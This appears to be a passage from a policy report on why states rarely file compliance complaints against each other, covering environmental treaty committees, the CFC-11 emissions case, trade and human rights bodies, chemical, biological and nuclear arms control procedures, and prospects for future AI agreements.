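Belarus, the only party to have left the convention, did so after a dispute that began with complaints from the public. The committee had found that Belarus harassed campaigners against the Ostrovets nuclear plant, about which Lithuania also complained. In 2021 the Belarusian authorities closed Ecohome, an environmental group that had been active in these cases.

When the parties met that October, Belarus opposed the draft decision on its compliance, and the others called a vote, the first in the convention's history. They decided to suspend Belarus's special rights and privileges under the convention from 1 February 2022 unless it allowed Ecohome to operate again. Belarus did not, and the suspension took effect. In July 2022 Belarus gave notice of withdrawal, citing what its officials called biased and political treatment, and it left the convention in October.

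Opponents of public complaints can point out that the people of Belarus lost the route altogether, in a country where they had few others. Bechtel also blames the vote for the departure. But the parties would have made Article 3(8) meaningless if they had let a government shut down a group that used the convention and face no consequences. Belarus was also breaking with European institutions for other reasons in 2022, so it might have left anyway. The route has not visibly put off new members, since Guinea-Bissau joined a year later.

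It is harder to defend the fact that a large party that objected to a finding could get more time, while an isolated one faced a vote. At the same 2021 meeting that outvoted Belarus, the EU got a finding against itself postponed, over the public's right to challenge decisions on state aid. The UK also got a postponement in 2025. Closing down an environmental group is admittedly more serious than either of those cases, and the EU did later move to change its rules.

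## Why states so rarely complain about each other

Parties to environmental treaties had filed only twelve complaints about one another by early 2024, though breaches were far more common. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have found many countries in breach, but none of those cases began with a complaint from another party. There are at least five possible explanations besides the usual one, that governments dislike accusing each other, and some of them fit the record better.

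### Six explanations

*State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees* puts hostility first among the reasons states rarely complain about each other. Governments see a complaint to an outside body as an escalation and usually make one only when talks have failed. A complaint also invites scrutiny in return, which the study calls a "boomerang effect". The accused government may look for breaches by its accuser, under the same treaty or another that both have joined, or bring up an unrelated dispute.

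Another explanation is that the complaining state gains too little. A government that complains about ozone-destroying gas from a distant factory bears the whole diplomatic burden but shares the benefit with nearly 200 other parties, each of which can hope that another will complain first.

States may also lack evidence they can use. Those that brought genocide cases to the International Court of Justice could draw on UN fact-finding missions and press reports, but breaches of environmental treaties attract much less attention. A government may know of a breach from sources it does not want to reveal. Members of the Montreal committee represent their governments, and according to the study, those who are civil servants may have a duty to pass on what they learn there.

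The outcome may not be worth the trouble either. A state that wants a finding of breach may instead get advice or an action plan for the accused state. Under some procedures, including Basel's, the complaining state has little or no part in the case after filing.

Under the last two explanations, the lack of complaints is harmless. Secretariats, experts and the public may already raise most breaches, so governments don't need to. Or the power to complain may deter breaches even when states don't use it, in which case having few complaints is a sign of success.

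| Explanation | What the record should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Fear of souring relations or of scrutiny in return | Fewest complaints between states that depend on each other; most where relations have already broken down |
| No gain of one's own | Complaints almost only from states that the breach harms directly |
| Lack of evidence | Complaints about things visible from outside; more of them as monitoring improves |
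| Weak outcome | More complaints where rulings are binding and the complainant takes part |
| Other routes do the work | More complaints where the other routes are missing or cannot detect the breach |
| Deterrence | Few breaches of the kind another party could complain about |

### A filing rule

A simple rule combines most of these explanations. It is an aid made for this text, not a finding from the literature. A state complains when

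p × G > R + S + E

Here p is the chance that the case changes the other state's conduct when nothing else would have, and G is what the complaining state gains from the change. R is the harm it suffers from retaliation and damaged relations, S is the harm from exposing its sources, and E is the expense and effort of gathering proof.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a dam would do 100 million dollars of damage to the country downstream, and that a complaint has a one in ten chance of preventing it. The complaint is then worth 10 million dollars to that country, so if complaining costs 4 million in all, the government files. Now suppose that a factory's emissions do a billion dollars of damage spread around the world, and that one country bears 1 per cent of it. At the same odds, a complaint is worth 100 million dollars to the world as a whole but only 1 million to that country. That is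 less than the 4 million it costs, so the country does not file.

Ten such countries complaining together would gain 10 million dollars in total for much the same cost, so joint complaints are an obvious remedy. The 57-member Organisation of Islamic Cooperation backed The Gambia when it sued Myanmar. South Africa's failed complaint under the Kyoto Protocol was also an attempt at a joint complaint.

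Governments do not calculate like this, and G need not be money. Australia sued Japan in 2010 over its whaling in the Southern Ocean. It claimed no injury of its own, but whaling was very unpopular with Australian voters. Australia won in 2014, and Japan left the whaling convention five years later.

### What the environmental complaints fit

Eleven of the twelve complaints were between neighbours, which counts against the view that states stay silent mainly for fear of souring relations. Neighbours share trade, rivers and border crossings, so they have the most to lose from a quarrel. Some of the complaints were between governments already on bad terms, such as Belarus and Poland. But Montenegro complained about Albania, its NATO ally, over a river that flows from one to the other.

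The clustering comes partly from the treaties themselves. Espoo, which accounts for nine of the complaints, deals with harm across borders, so neighbours are almost the only states with anything to complain about. Montreal is more informative because any party may complain about any other. Its lack of complaints fits the rule, since each party's own gain is tiny.

Weak outcomes explain less of the difference between the two treaties. Espoo's committee can offer a complainant no more than Montreal's can, and probably less, because the Montreal parties can attach conditions to aid and have restricted a country's exports. Exclusion from the case doesn't explain the difference either, since a state involved in a Montreal case may join the committee's discussion and Espoo complainants have stayed involved for years.

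*State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees* argues that courts offer fairer procedures and binding decisions, and that this partly explains why states are bringing more environmental cases against each other in court. Its four examples are weak evidence for this. Two are requests for advisory opinions, in which no state is accused, and one is about a maritime boundary. The fourth, Costa Rica's claim for compensation from Nicaragua, is again between neighbours.

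The other routes explain part of why states so rarely complain. When the Montreal secretariat already checks every country's figures, a complaint from another state adds almost nothing, so p is close to zero. But states complained just as rarely when the other routes were idle, as in the early years of the Basel and Cartagena committees. A better test is a serious breach that the usual routes could not detect, and the Montreal Protocol had one in 2018.

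### The CFC-11 emissions

In May 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported that the concentration of CFC-11, a banned chemical used to make foam, had fallen only about half as fast since 2013 as in the previous decade. Their measurements suggested new production, most likely in East Asia, but did not identify a country.

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a London campaign group, followed up the lead. Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, draws partly on notes taken at the meetings to describe what happened next. EIA bought chemicals from Chinese suppliers online, had them tested, and found CFC-11 in the mixtures that factories use to make rigid foam. It thought price was the motive. China had tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012 and then begun to phase out the legal substitute, which became more expensive. EIA estimated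 that China had emitted 10,000 to 12,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year from 2012 to 2017.

EIA gave the Chinese authorities the names of 19 firms in June and early July. It published its report just before the parties' working group met in July, and handed out copies at the meeting. The EU asked for the emissions to go on the agenda, and China supported the request. Samoa's delegate said that if large producers were not complying, the efforts of small island states would be wasted. Japan questioned whether donors could keep paying the same amount into the Multilateral Fund if developing countries were still producing CFC-11. Micronesia wanted an on-site investigation. According to IISD (2018), a research institute that reports on treaty meetings, delegates agreed to "definitively quantify, locate and halt these emissions".

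On the last day, China attacked the EIA report as uncorroborated and called its claims "baseless accusations". China said nine of the 19 firms had shown no sign of CFC-11 and inquiries into the rest were continuing. It praised the scientists but suggested they could warn governments informally before publishing.

Chinese inspectors visited 1,172 companies between August and October. They found CFC-11 in products from ten companies and discovered two production sites with 29.9 tonnes. When the parties met in November, China admitted that its monitoring of ozone-depleting substances was "extremely weak". The parties adopted a decision that did not name China. According to UNEP, it encouraged further research and measurement and asked the secretariat for an overview of the procedures for reviewing compliance.

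The following May, Rigby and colleagues traced about 7,000 tonnes a year of extra CFC-11 emissions mainly to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They combined wind models with readings from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, two stations downwind of eastern China. The stations had recorded spikes of CFC-11 as polluted air passed over them, and Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that the spikes grew after 2012. UNEP notes that nobody could locate the rest of the global rise, because the stations did not cover enough of the world.

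China ran a second inspection campaign that summer. It gave inspectors portable detectors, opened a hotline that rewarded informers, and later raised the penalties. It prosecuted a company for using the gas, the first such case in the country, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone-killer gases*. IISD later reported that levels had returned to where they stood before 2012, and that the treaty's scientific panel thought a significant effect on the ozone layer's recovery was unlikely.

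No party ever filed a complaint. Lack of evidence cannot be the whole reason, because from May 2019 any government could have attached a published study that named two provinces. The other parts of the filing rule explain this better. Each country's share of the damage was small, and accusing China was risky. China had also begun inspections before the location was known, so by 2019 there was little conduct left for a complaint to change.

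The committee's practice might also have been an obstacle to a complaint. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025), which cites the ozone secretariat, the committee considers only reported production above the limits and has not treated illegal production as a compliance issue. The parties were supposed to review the procedure again by the end of 2003, but in 2002 they could not agree on a proposal to strengthen it, and they have not reviewed it since.

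Governments had a less confrontational option, which does not appear in the treaty's rules on who may start a case. By asking for an agenda item on "unexpected emissions", the EU could raise the breach without accusing anyone, and China could support the item without admitting anything. Every delegation knew which country was under suspicion. Yang thinks China's quick and public response reassured the other parties and so allowed China to avoid "formal attribution and penalty".

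Raising the issue as an agenda item worked, but it left the emissions only partly explained. The two sites that inspectors found in 2018 held CFC-11 equal to less than half a per cent of eastern China's annual emissions. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions*, a briefing from about three years after the discovery, argues that China's enforcement data did not explain the scale of the emissions. A formal complaint would have given China three months to reply and then put the file before the committee, whereas an agenda item sets no deadline and does not require any particular country to answer.

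The parties have since handled a similar problem in the same way. Scientists found more HFC-23 in the air than governments' reports could explain. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making certain refrigerants. In 2024 the United States proposed a decision on these emissions, China proposed its own, and a group of delegates negotiated a common text. Yang regards the process as aimed at China, but the parties again negotiated about a gas rather than bringing a case against a country.

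### Trade, human rights and labour

Complaints between states are common in one field and rare in most others. The figures below are approximate.

| Body | Complaints between states | What a successful complainant gets |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental compliance committees | 12 by early 2024 | Findings and recommendations |
| World Trade Organization (WTO) | More than 600 since 1995 | A binding ruling, and permission to retaliate if the loser ignores it |
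| UN human rights treaty committees | None before 2018, when two states complained about three others | A conciliation report |
| European Court of Human Rights and its former commission | Somewhat over 30 since 1956 | A binding judgment |
| International Labour Organization (ILO) | A handful since 1919 | Recommendations from a commission of inquiry |

Trade complaints are frequent because the complainant gains directly. If one country wrongly blocks another's steel, the exporting country's firms lose sales, and they bring the evidence to their own government. Retaliation happens, but it doesn't stop governments when the stakes are high. In October 2004, the United States complained about European subsidies to Airbus, and the European Community complained about American subsidies to Boeing the same day.

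Whether a state stands to gain affects its decision to complain, even when the rules do not require it to have a stake. In the 1990s the United States challenged Europe's banana import rules although it exported almost no bananas. The WTO's appeal judges held that the United States did not need to show a legal interest to bring the case. But American companies traded Latin American bananas, so the government had a reason to act.

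The same governments complain less when a breach harms everyone a little. WTO members must regularly report their subsidies, and many don't. Any member may report subsidies that another has failed to report, as the United States did in 2011 for about 200 Chinese programmes. Governments have seldom used this right, even though they already have trade lawyers in Geneva.

Trade also provides the best evidence that states complain less when a complaint is likely to achieve little. Since December 2019 the WTO has had no working appeals body, because the United States blocked new appointments. A losing government can therefore stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing it. Members filed 39 complaints in 2018 and five in 2020. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because 2018 was an unusually busy year of tariff disputes and 2020 was the first year of the pandemic, but members still filed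 about ten or fewer in each of the next four years.

The prospect of a binding judgment is not enough to make states complain about each other. Any member of the European human rights system can take another to court without being injured itself, and the judgment binds the loser. Yet governments have brought only some thirty cases in nearly seventy years, while the court has given more than 20,000 judgments for individuals. Most of the cases between states involve a territorial conflict or the complaining state's own people. In the main exceptions, the complaining states had little to gain. In 1967, for example, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained about torture and repression under the Greek military government. Greece left the Council of Europe in 1969 when it faced suspension.

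Under the UN convention against racial discrimination, no state filed a complaint against another for 49 years. In March 2018 Qatar complained about Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had cut off relations with it the year before, and in April Palestine complained about Israel. Both were acting for their own people, and neither had much of a relationship left to damage. After the Gulf states made peace in January 2021, Qatar put its complaints on hold.

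*State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees* records that the UN committee could not at first decide Qatar's case because the case was legally complex and the committee lacked resources. Kyoto's committee also had trouble with its first complaint from a party. A committee that has never handled such a case may handle it badly or slowly, so long disuse lowers the next complainant's chance of success.

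In the ILO, the UN agency for labour standards, governments can complain about one another, but so can the delegates of trade unions and employers. In 1961 Ghana complained about forced labour in Portugal's African colonies. Later that year Portugal complained about forced labour in Liberia, which had just asked the UN Security Council to discuss Angola, then a Portuguese colony. A state that criticises another in one organisation can therefore face retaliation in a different one. Since then, France has complained about Panama and Tunisia about Libya. But union delegates have no diplomatic or trade relations to protect, and most of the ILO's roughly fifteen commissions of inquiry followed complaints by workers' or employers' delegates or a decision of its governing body.

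### Deterrence or disuse

These comparisons best support the explanation that states rarely complain when they have nothing to gain themselves. It accounts for the complaints by neighbours and steel exporters, and for the silence on missing subsidy reports. Fear of souring relations also matters, but a large enough gain can outweigh it. Other routes explain some of the silence at Montreal and the ILO. Evidence and outcomes matter less in the environmental record, but the risk of exposing sources should deter complaints more where only spies or satellites can detect a breach, as in arms control.

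Deterrence is the hardest to test, because a complaint requires both a breach and a government willing to file:

complaints = breaches × share of breaches that lead to a complaint

A treaty that is breached twice, with a one in two chance of a complaint each time, can be expected to produce one complaint. So can a treaty that is breached a hundred times with a one in a hundred chance each time. Under the first treaty, the power to complain may well be deterring governments, while under the second, states have almost stopped using it. Telling the two apart requires an independent count of breaches.

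UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025) states that the parties to the Montreal Protocol declared only five countries in breach of their limits on controlled chemicals in the ten years to 2024. That is very few for a treaty with 198 parties and could be evidence of deterrence, but the count relies on governments' own reports, so it leaves out the thousands of tonnes of CFC-11 that nobody reported. When other evidence revealed breaches under Montreal and Basel, no party complained about any of them. This points to disuse rather than deterrence, at least for the breaches that came to light.

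The rarity of complaints doesn't rule out deterrence. A government may change course after another privately warns that it will file, leaving nothing on the public record. At the WTO this stage is visible because a complaint formally begins with a request for talks, and roughly four in ten cases never reach a panel of judges. Most environmental treaties keep no record of such talks. China may have acted faster in 2018 because a formal case was possible, or it may only have wanted to protect its reputation and the prospects of its chemical industry.

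Governments that might break a treaty can also see how rarely anyone complains. No party has complained about another under the Montreal Protocol in more than thirty years, so a government thinking of breaking it has little reason to expect a complaint. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could have reasoned the same way about the racial discrimination convention before Qatar used it to complain about them.

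## How rival states have raised breaches of arms control treaties

Great powers accuse each other of breaching arms control treaties, which seldom happens before environmental committees. The alleged breach is often a secret programme that only spies or satellites can detect. The treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons differ widely on who may start a case.

| Treaty | Who may start what | Use up to late 2026, as far as is publicly known |
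|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any party can question another or demand an inspection anywhere on its territory; the Director-General can send a fact-finding mission | Questions to and from Russia; missions to Syria; no inspection demanded by a party |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Any party can ask for a meeting of all parties or complain to the UN Security Council | Meetings in 1997 and 2022; one complaint, in 2022 |
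| Nuclear safeguards agreements | The Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can request a special inspection; its Board of Governors decides whether there is a breach | North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993 |

### Chemical weapons: questions and challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Its 193 parties run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. An Executive Council of 41 states oversees compliance, and a permanent staff under the Director-General carries out inspections.

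Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a party that doubts another's compliance can write to it directly and is entitled to an answer within ten days. It can also send its question through the Executive Council, which must forward it within 24 hours, and the same ten-day limit applies. If the answer is inadequate, the Council can ask for more information and have experts examine the evidence. The questioning state can then request a special session of the Council and, if its doubts remain after 60 days, a special conference of all the parties.

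The same article lets any party demand a "challenge inspection" of any place on another party's territory. The demand must include the information behind the suspicion. The Director-General checks that the demand is complete, then sends it to the accused government at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the border. The government must let them in, though it may shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

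A state that alleges a breach normally needs a majority to get an investigation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection demanded by one member goes ahead unless at least three quarters of the Executive Council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it because the demand is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither government involved may vote. The Council later reviews whether there was a breach and whether the complainant abused its right to demand an inspection. If the complainant did abuse it, the Council may consider making that state pay some of the costs.

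No party appears to have demanded a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. In the early years the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention but never asked for an inspection. Iran denied the accusations. In April 2018, after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have demanded an inspection instead.

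A government has reasons to hesitate before demanding an inspection, even when the votes favour it. The accused state may empty a small laboratory before the inspectors arrive, and their report would then help exonerate the state. The accused state also sees the information in the demand. Meier and Kelle (2021), two arms control researchers, add that a state such as Russia could respond with a demand of its own or threaten to leave the treaty.

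In Syria, the OPCW's staff did much of what a complaining state might have done. According to the International Peace Institute (2017), the Director-General can set up a fact-finding mission in response to serious allegations of chemical weapons use, without a request from a party. In 2020, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* calls this the first time the staff formally accused a party of using chemical weapons. The parties suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

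### The questions about Navalny

Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, fell ill on a flight over Siberia on 20 August 2020. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden found that someone had poisoned him with Novichok, a type of nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union, and the OPCW reached the same conclusion from its own analysis.

Russia asked the OPCW for technical help on 1 October 2020. The Director-General replied the next day that he could send a team at short notice, but the team never went. *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia over chemical weapons* (Daily Times) reports that he blamed conditions set by the Russian authorities. The Russian Federation (2021) said it had wanted to work with the OPCW's experts to analyse samples taken from Navalny in the Siberian city of Omsk, and blamed others for the breakdown.

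On 5 October 2021 the United Kingdom and 44 other states sent Russia written questions about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny under the ten-day procedure. They asked what Russia had done in response, what its inquiries had found, what it would do next and where its cooperation with the OPCW stood. As Meier and Kelle point out, the states framed the attack as a possible failure by Russia to enforce the chemical weapons ban at home. This gave Moscow a way to answer without admitting that the state had ordered the attack, even though the United States was openly saying that Russian agents had carried it out.

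Russia replied two days later with a 235-page file of correspondence, news articles and questions that a far-right party had asked in the German parliament. It also put its own questions to Germany, France and Sweden, with a deadline of 16 October. TASS, the Russian state news agency, also lists the United Kingdom among the recipients. Russia asked its questions under the same paragraph of the convention as the Western states, so the same ten-day limit applied.

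Any of the 45 states could then have gone to the Executive Council, but none appears to have done so. After Navalny died in custody in February 2024, a group of states referred back to the 2021 questions in a joint statement to the Council. The German Foreign Office published the statement.

An opinion article in The Hill argued that the exchange had backfired by giving Russia's diplomats an opportunity to sow doubt and delay action. The exchange does seem to have caused delay, but the questions also showed that Russia would not use a mild procedure it had itself proposed in 2018, after the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal was poisoned in England.

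### Cuba's complaint about the United States

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Article V requires the parties to consult one another about problems, and later agreements let any party request a meeting of all parties. Article VI lets a party take a complaint, with all possible evidence, to the UN Security Council, which may open an investigation.

Cuba was the first state to request a consultative meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention. On 21 October 1996 a US State Department plane used for spraying drug crops crossed the island on an authorised flight. A Cuban airline pilot flying below reported seeing it release something. Weeks later, Cuban farmers found *Thrips palmi*, a crop-eating insect, in their fields. In an exchange of notes, the United States said that its pilot had used a smoke generator to make his plane visible to the other aircraft, and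 that the spray tanks held extra fuel. Cuba did not accept this, and at the end of June 1997 it asked Russia, one of the three states that formally administer the treaty, to convene the parties.

The United States called Cuba's charge "ridiculous" but attended the meeting to show support for the convention, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997). An American entomologist told the newspaper that the insect was already widespread in the Caribbean, which made an ordinary infestation plausible. The meeting in Geneva lasted three days. The United Nations' *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) records that some governments thought Cuba's questions were still open, while others thought that holding the meeting had fulfilled the duty to consult.

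The parties left the matter to the British chairman and six vice-chairs, among them Canada, Iran and Russia. According to Lentzos and Littlewood (2022), eight parties, including Canada, saw no link between the flight and the insects, China and Vietnam said they could not tell, and only North Korea supported Cuba. In December the group reported that it could not reach consensus because the case was technically complex, too much time had passed and detailed information was lacking.

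Cuba had no more success than the environmental complainants who lacked proof, but 74 parties heard its case, including the United States, which it had accused. Cuba did not take the case to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

Lentzos and Littlewood note that states are supposed to consult first and go to the Security Council only if that fails. In 2022 Russia went to the Council first. After invading Ukraine that February, it told the Council several times that the United States was running military biological programmes in Ukrainian laboratories. UN officials said they knew of no such programmes. On 13 June Russia sent the United States a diplomatic note, which the Americans said contained assertions but no questions. On 29 June it requested a meeting of the parties.

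The meeting ran from 5 to 9 September, after a short opening session in August, and 89 parties attended. They met in private and kept no summary records, according to the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022), but more than 70 working papers are public. Russia relied on four things:

- an American patent that it thought could be useful in biological warfare;
- collections of microbes in Ukrainian laboratories that it said had little to do with local diseases;
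- a Turkish-made drone with equipment that could spray more than 20 litres;
- US defence funding for the laboratories.

Ukraine and the United States answered these points in statements and technical briefings.

*Biological weapon allegations*, by Lentzos, sorts the governments by their responses. Only Russia alleged a breach. Eight states, including China, Cuba and Iran, supported Russia's use of the procedure or said Russia had raised questions worth answering. Forty-two rejected the allegations, 12 took no side and 25 put nothing in writing. The parties reached no consensus on the outcome.

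In late October Russia made the first complaint to the Security Council in the convention's history. Its draft resolution would have set up a commission of all 15 Council members to report by 30 November. The resolution failed on 2 November, with two votes in favour (Russia and China), three against (the United States, Britain and France) and ten abstentions. It needed nine votes in favour, and even with nine, any one of the three votes against would have vetoed it.

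The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* (2022) records governments' objections to the investigation Russia proposed. Mexico said that Russia had not supplied the evidence Article VI requires, and that a commission could not do the work in 28 days. Ghana wanted a compelling case before any formal investigation. The United Arab Emirates was wary of setting a precedent without broad agreement. Norway objected that Russia had written the resolution on its own complaint. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, neither the accuser nor the accused may vote on whether to stop an inspection.

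The United States, France, Ireland and others called the complaint disinformation meant to justify the invasion. There are good grounds for this judgment about motive. Russia had aired the allegations in public before it sent any questions, it presented the same evidence in October as in September, and the commission it proposed had no working methods and almost no time to investigate. China argued that Russia's questions were still unanswered and that a fair investigation could settle them. This argument would have been stronger if Russia had proposed a workable investigation.

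Russia's complaint may also hurt states with honest complaints. It is the only precedent for a complaint under Article VI, and most of the Council regarded it as baseless. No state appears to have used the procedure since. Lentzos warns that Russia could request further meetings whenever it liked.

### The special inspection in North Korea

Nuclear treaties rely much less on one state accusing another. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If inspectors find inconsistencies in a country's declarations, the IAEA's Director General can request a special inspection of undeclared sites. The agency's Board of Governors, made up of some 35 states, can then find a breach and report it to the UN Security Council.

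North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its inspection agreement did not take effect until April 1992. Inspectors arrived soon after it submitted its first report that May. According to the IAEA, the inspectors' analysis did not match the plutonium and nuclear waste North Korea had declared, which suggested it had more plutonium than it had reported. The agency asked to see two sites that seemed to be stores for nuclear waste, and North Korea refused.

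American intelligence had found the two sites, which North Korea had tried to camouflage. On 9 February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection. When North Korea refused again, the agency's staff took the case to a special meeting of the Board.

One speaker in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video history from the American national laboratory PNNL, argues that this meeting mattered more for the evidence presented than for the request. It was the first time the staff had shown the Board information from a third party. Until then, he says, the Board had held that the staff should not use information that not every state could provide. Afterwards, governments understood that the agency would routinely accept such information.

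The case rested on samples the inspectors had taken themselves as well as on American intelligence, so a government that distrusted the American photographs could still ask why North Korea's figures did not match the samples. The photographs suggested where the missing material might be.

North Korea did not give way despite the additional evidence, and on 12 March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the IAEA Board found it in breach and referred the matter to the Security Council, which called on it to comply on 11 May. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June. The following year it hurriedly unloaded the fuel from its reactor, destroying evidence inspectors needed to work out how much plutonium it had made. Former US president Jimmy Carter visited in June 1994, and that October the United States and North Korea agreed that North Korea would freeze its reactors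 in exchange for new ones of a less dangerous type.

That agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the NPT the next year, tested a nuclear device in 2006 and expelled the last inspectors in 2009. Going through the agency worked well for detecting the breach and establishing it officially, but could not undo it.

### Why proof is hard to share

The American photographs are an example of what the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call the disclosure dilemma. A state that knows of a breach may want to prove it, but the proof can reveal how the state found out. Their book *Secrets in Global Governance* gives an example from the wars in Yugoslavia. After Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, Serbian leaders went back to destroy the graves and scatter the evidence.

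They call what a state gains by exposing a violator the "incrimination benefit", and what it loses when others change their behaviour the "adaptation cost". A dilemma exists only when both are significant. If the accused already knows about the satellite, or cannot afford to hide the site, publishing the evidence does little harm. The same dilemma arises with companies' secrets, such as prices and production costs in a trade dispute. In the filing rule above, the adaptation cost is the harm from exposing sources.

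A state that removes the sensitive details from its evidence seldom persuades others, since they cannot check the claim and know that the accuser has an interest in the outcome. Sharing the full evidence with close allies is not enough either, because in a body such as the IAEA's Board the accuser also needs the votes of governments it would not trust with raw intelligence.

Their answer is an international organisation with what they call a confidentiality system. A state gives the evidence privately to a few members of staff, who store it securely, check it and publish only their conclusion. A simplified version, with invented figures, shows what this changes. Suppose that exposing a breach is worth 10 to a state and that revealing its source would cost it 15. Then

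gain from publishing = 10 − 15 = −5

so it stays silent. Now suppose that other governments trust the organisation enough to preserve 70 per cent of the benefit, and that the risk of leaks leaves 20 per cent of the cost:

gain from telling the organisation = 0.7 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 4

The state now has a reason to share what it knows. But if other governments think the organisation works for the accuser, and only 20 per cent of the benefit remains, the net gain falls to −1 and the state again stays silent. Carnegie and Carson therefore say that the organisation needs a reputation for unbiased, technical judgment as well as the ability to keep secrets.

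One study found that almost half of international organisations have some way of protecting sensitive information, and that leaks from those it examined were rare. The evidence on leaks comes partly from interviews with practitioners, who may not know of every leak and have some interest in sounding reliable. One interviewee admitted that his organisation's members expected a few states to be reading some of its systems, but he thought it was still worth protecting the information from everyone else.

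### When the trusted body looks like one side's instrument

Carnegie and Carson point out that when an organisation depends on a few states for secret information, those states can turn the supply on and off, and so influence which countries come under scrutiny. A state with many satellites can send a steady stream of evidence about its enemies and none about its friends, so the overall picture may be unfair even if every item is accurate. The IAEA Board's old rule against information that not all states could provide prevented this, but it also left the agency with little evidence when a country hid something.

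Accused governments claim bias whether or not the claim is justified. North Korea had accused the IAEA of bias by November 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times article *N. Korea Still Suspected of Making Nuclear Arms* (1993). Russia says that Western states use the OPCW for geopolitical ends. It also exploited the secrecy around the Navalny evidence, claiming in November 2021 that its accusers "intentionally hide data that they say they possess". Withholding details may protect a source or stop the recipe for a poison from spreading, but it gives the accused something to complain about.

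A state's suspicion that inspections are being used for spying is sometimes correct. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The Security Council replaced the inspection body that December.

In 2018 Israel took a large archive of nuclear documents from a Tehran warehouse and shared it with the IAEA. The agency used such information alongside its own sampling to question Iran about undeclared sites. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Iranian officials said the Board's decision had prepared the way for the attack. Within weeks Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency, which lost access even though its inspectors' findings did not depend on who had supplied the documents.

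### What rivals tend to do

Rivals usually talk privately before they use a treaty's procedures. Cuba and the United States exchanged notes for months, and the North Korean crisis eased only when the United States negotiated with North Korea directly. Private talks let a government hint at what it knows without revealing how it found out. But other states may never learn of the breach, and the talks can continue for years without a result.

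When talks fail or look pointless, governments often accuse each other in public without filing a formal complaint. In May 2002, the American official John Bolton claimed in a speech at a Washington think tank that Cuba was developing biological weapons (Brugger, 2002, *Says Cuba Has Limited Germ Weapons Effort*). A government that makes an accusation in a speech does not have to present evidence that others can test, and the accused has no right of reply.

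In 2014 the United States announced that Russia had tested a cruise missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For about three years the United States did not publicly name the missile, apparently to protect its sources, and Russia replied that the Americans had not said what they were accusing it of. The treaty had only a commission of the two sides, with no neutral staff to examine the evidence. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

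A state with good intelligence can act more quietly by passing it to a treaty's secretariat, but only if the parties allow the staff to receive such information and act on it. The Biological Weapons Convention has a small support office with no power to investigate, so in 2022 no state could have submitted evidence in confidence and expected a finding.

Most formal complaints have come from states whose relations with the accused were already so poor that a complaint could do little further damage, and some were made for show. Russia's complaint to the Security Council is the clearest example, and its counter-questions about Navalny seem to be another. States can easily file complaints for show when there is no penalty for a baseless case. The Chemical Weapons Convention's review for abuse could deter them, but it applies only to challenge inspections, which no state has ever requested.

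## Which routes rival states in AI would use and which they would avoid

Rival states in AI have not yet agreed to binding limits on the technology, so there are no complaints to study. The direct evidence is a few promises between the United States and China, some laws about companies, and draft treaties that no government has adopted. Any prediction beyond that must rely on older treaties. Under those, rivals usually talked privately first and filed formal complaints mainly when relations were already bad.

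### What existed in late 2026

No AI agreement appears to have had a compliance committee by November 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey from April, places international plans to limit computing power at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage". *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists weak compliance and the mild consequences of violations among the gaps in AI governance. It proposes continuously reviewing each country's compliance, and offers the WTO's trade policy reviews as one model. Such a review would check every country in the same way, so no country would have to file a complaint.

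The United States and China have come closest to an arrangement of their own. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council used "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries were due to hold the dialogue by November.

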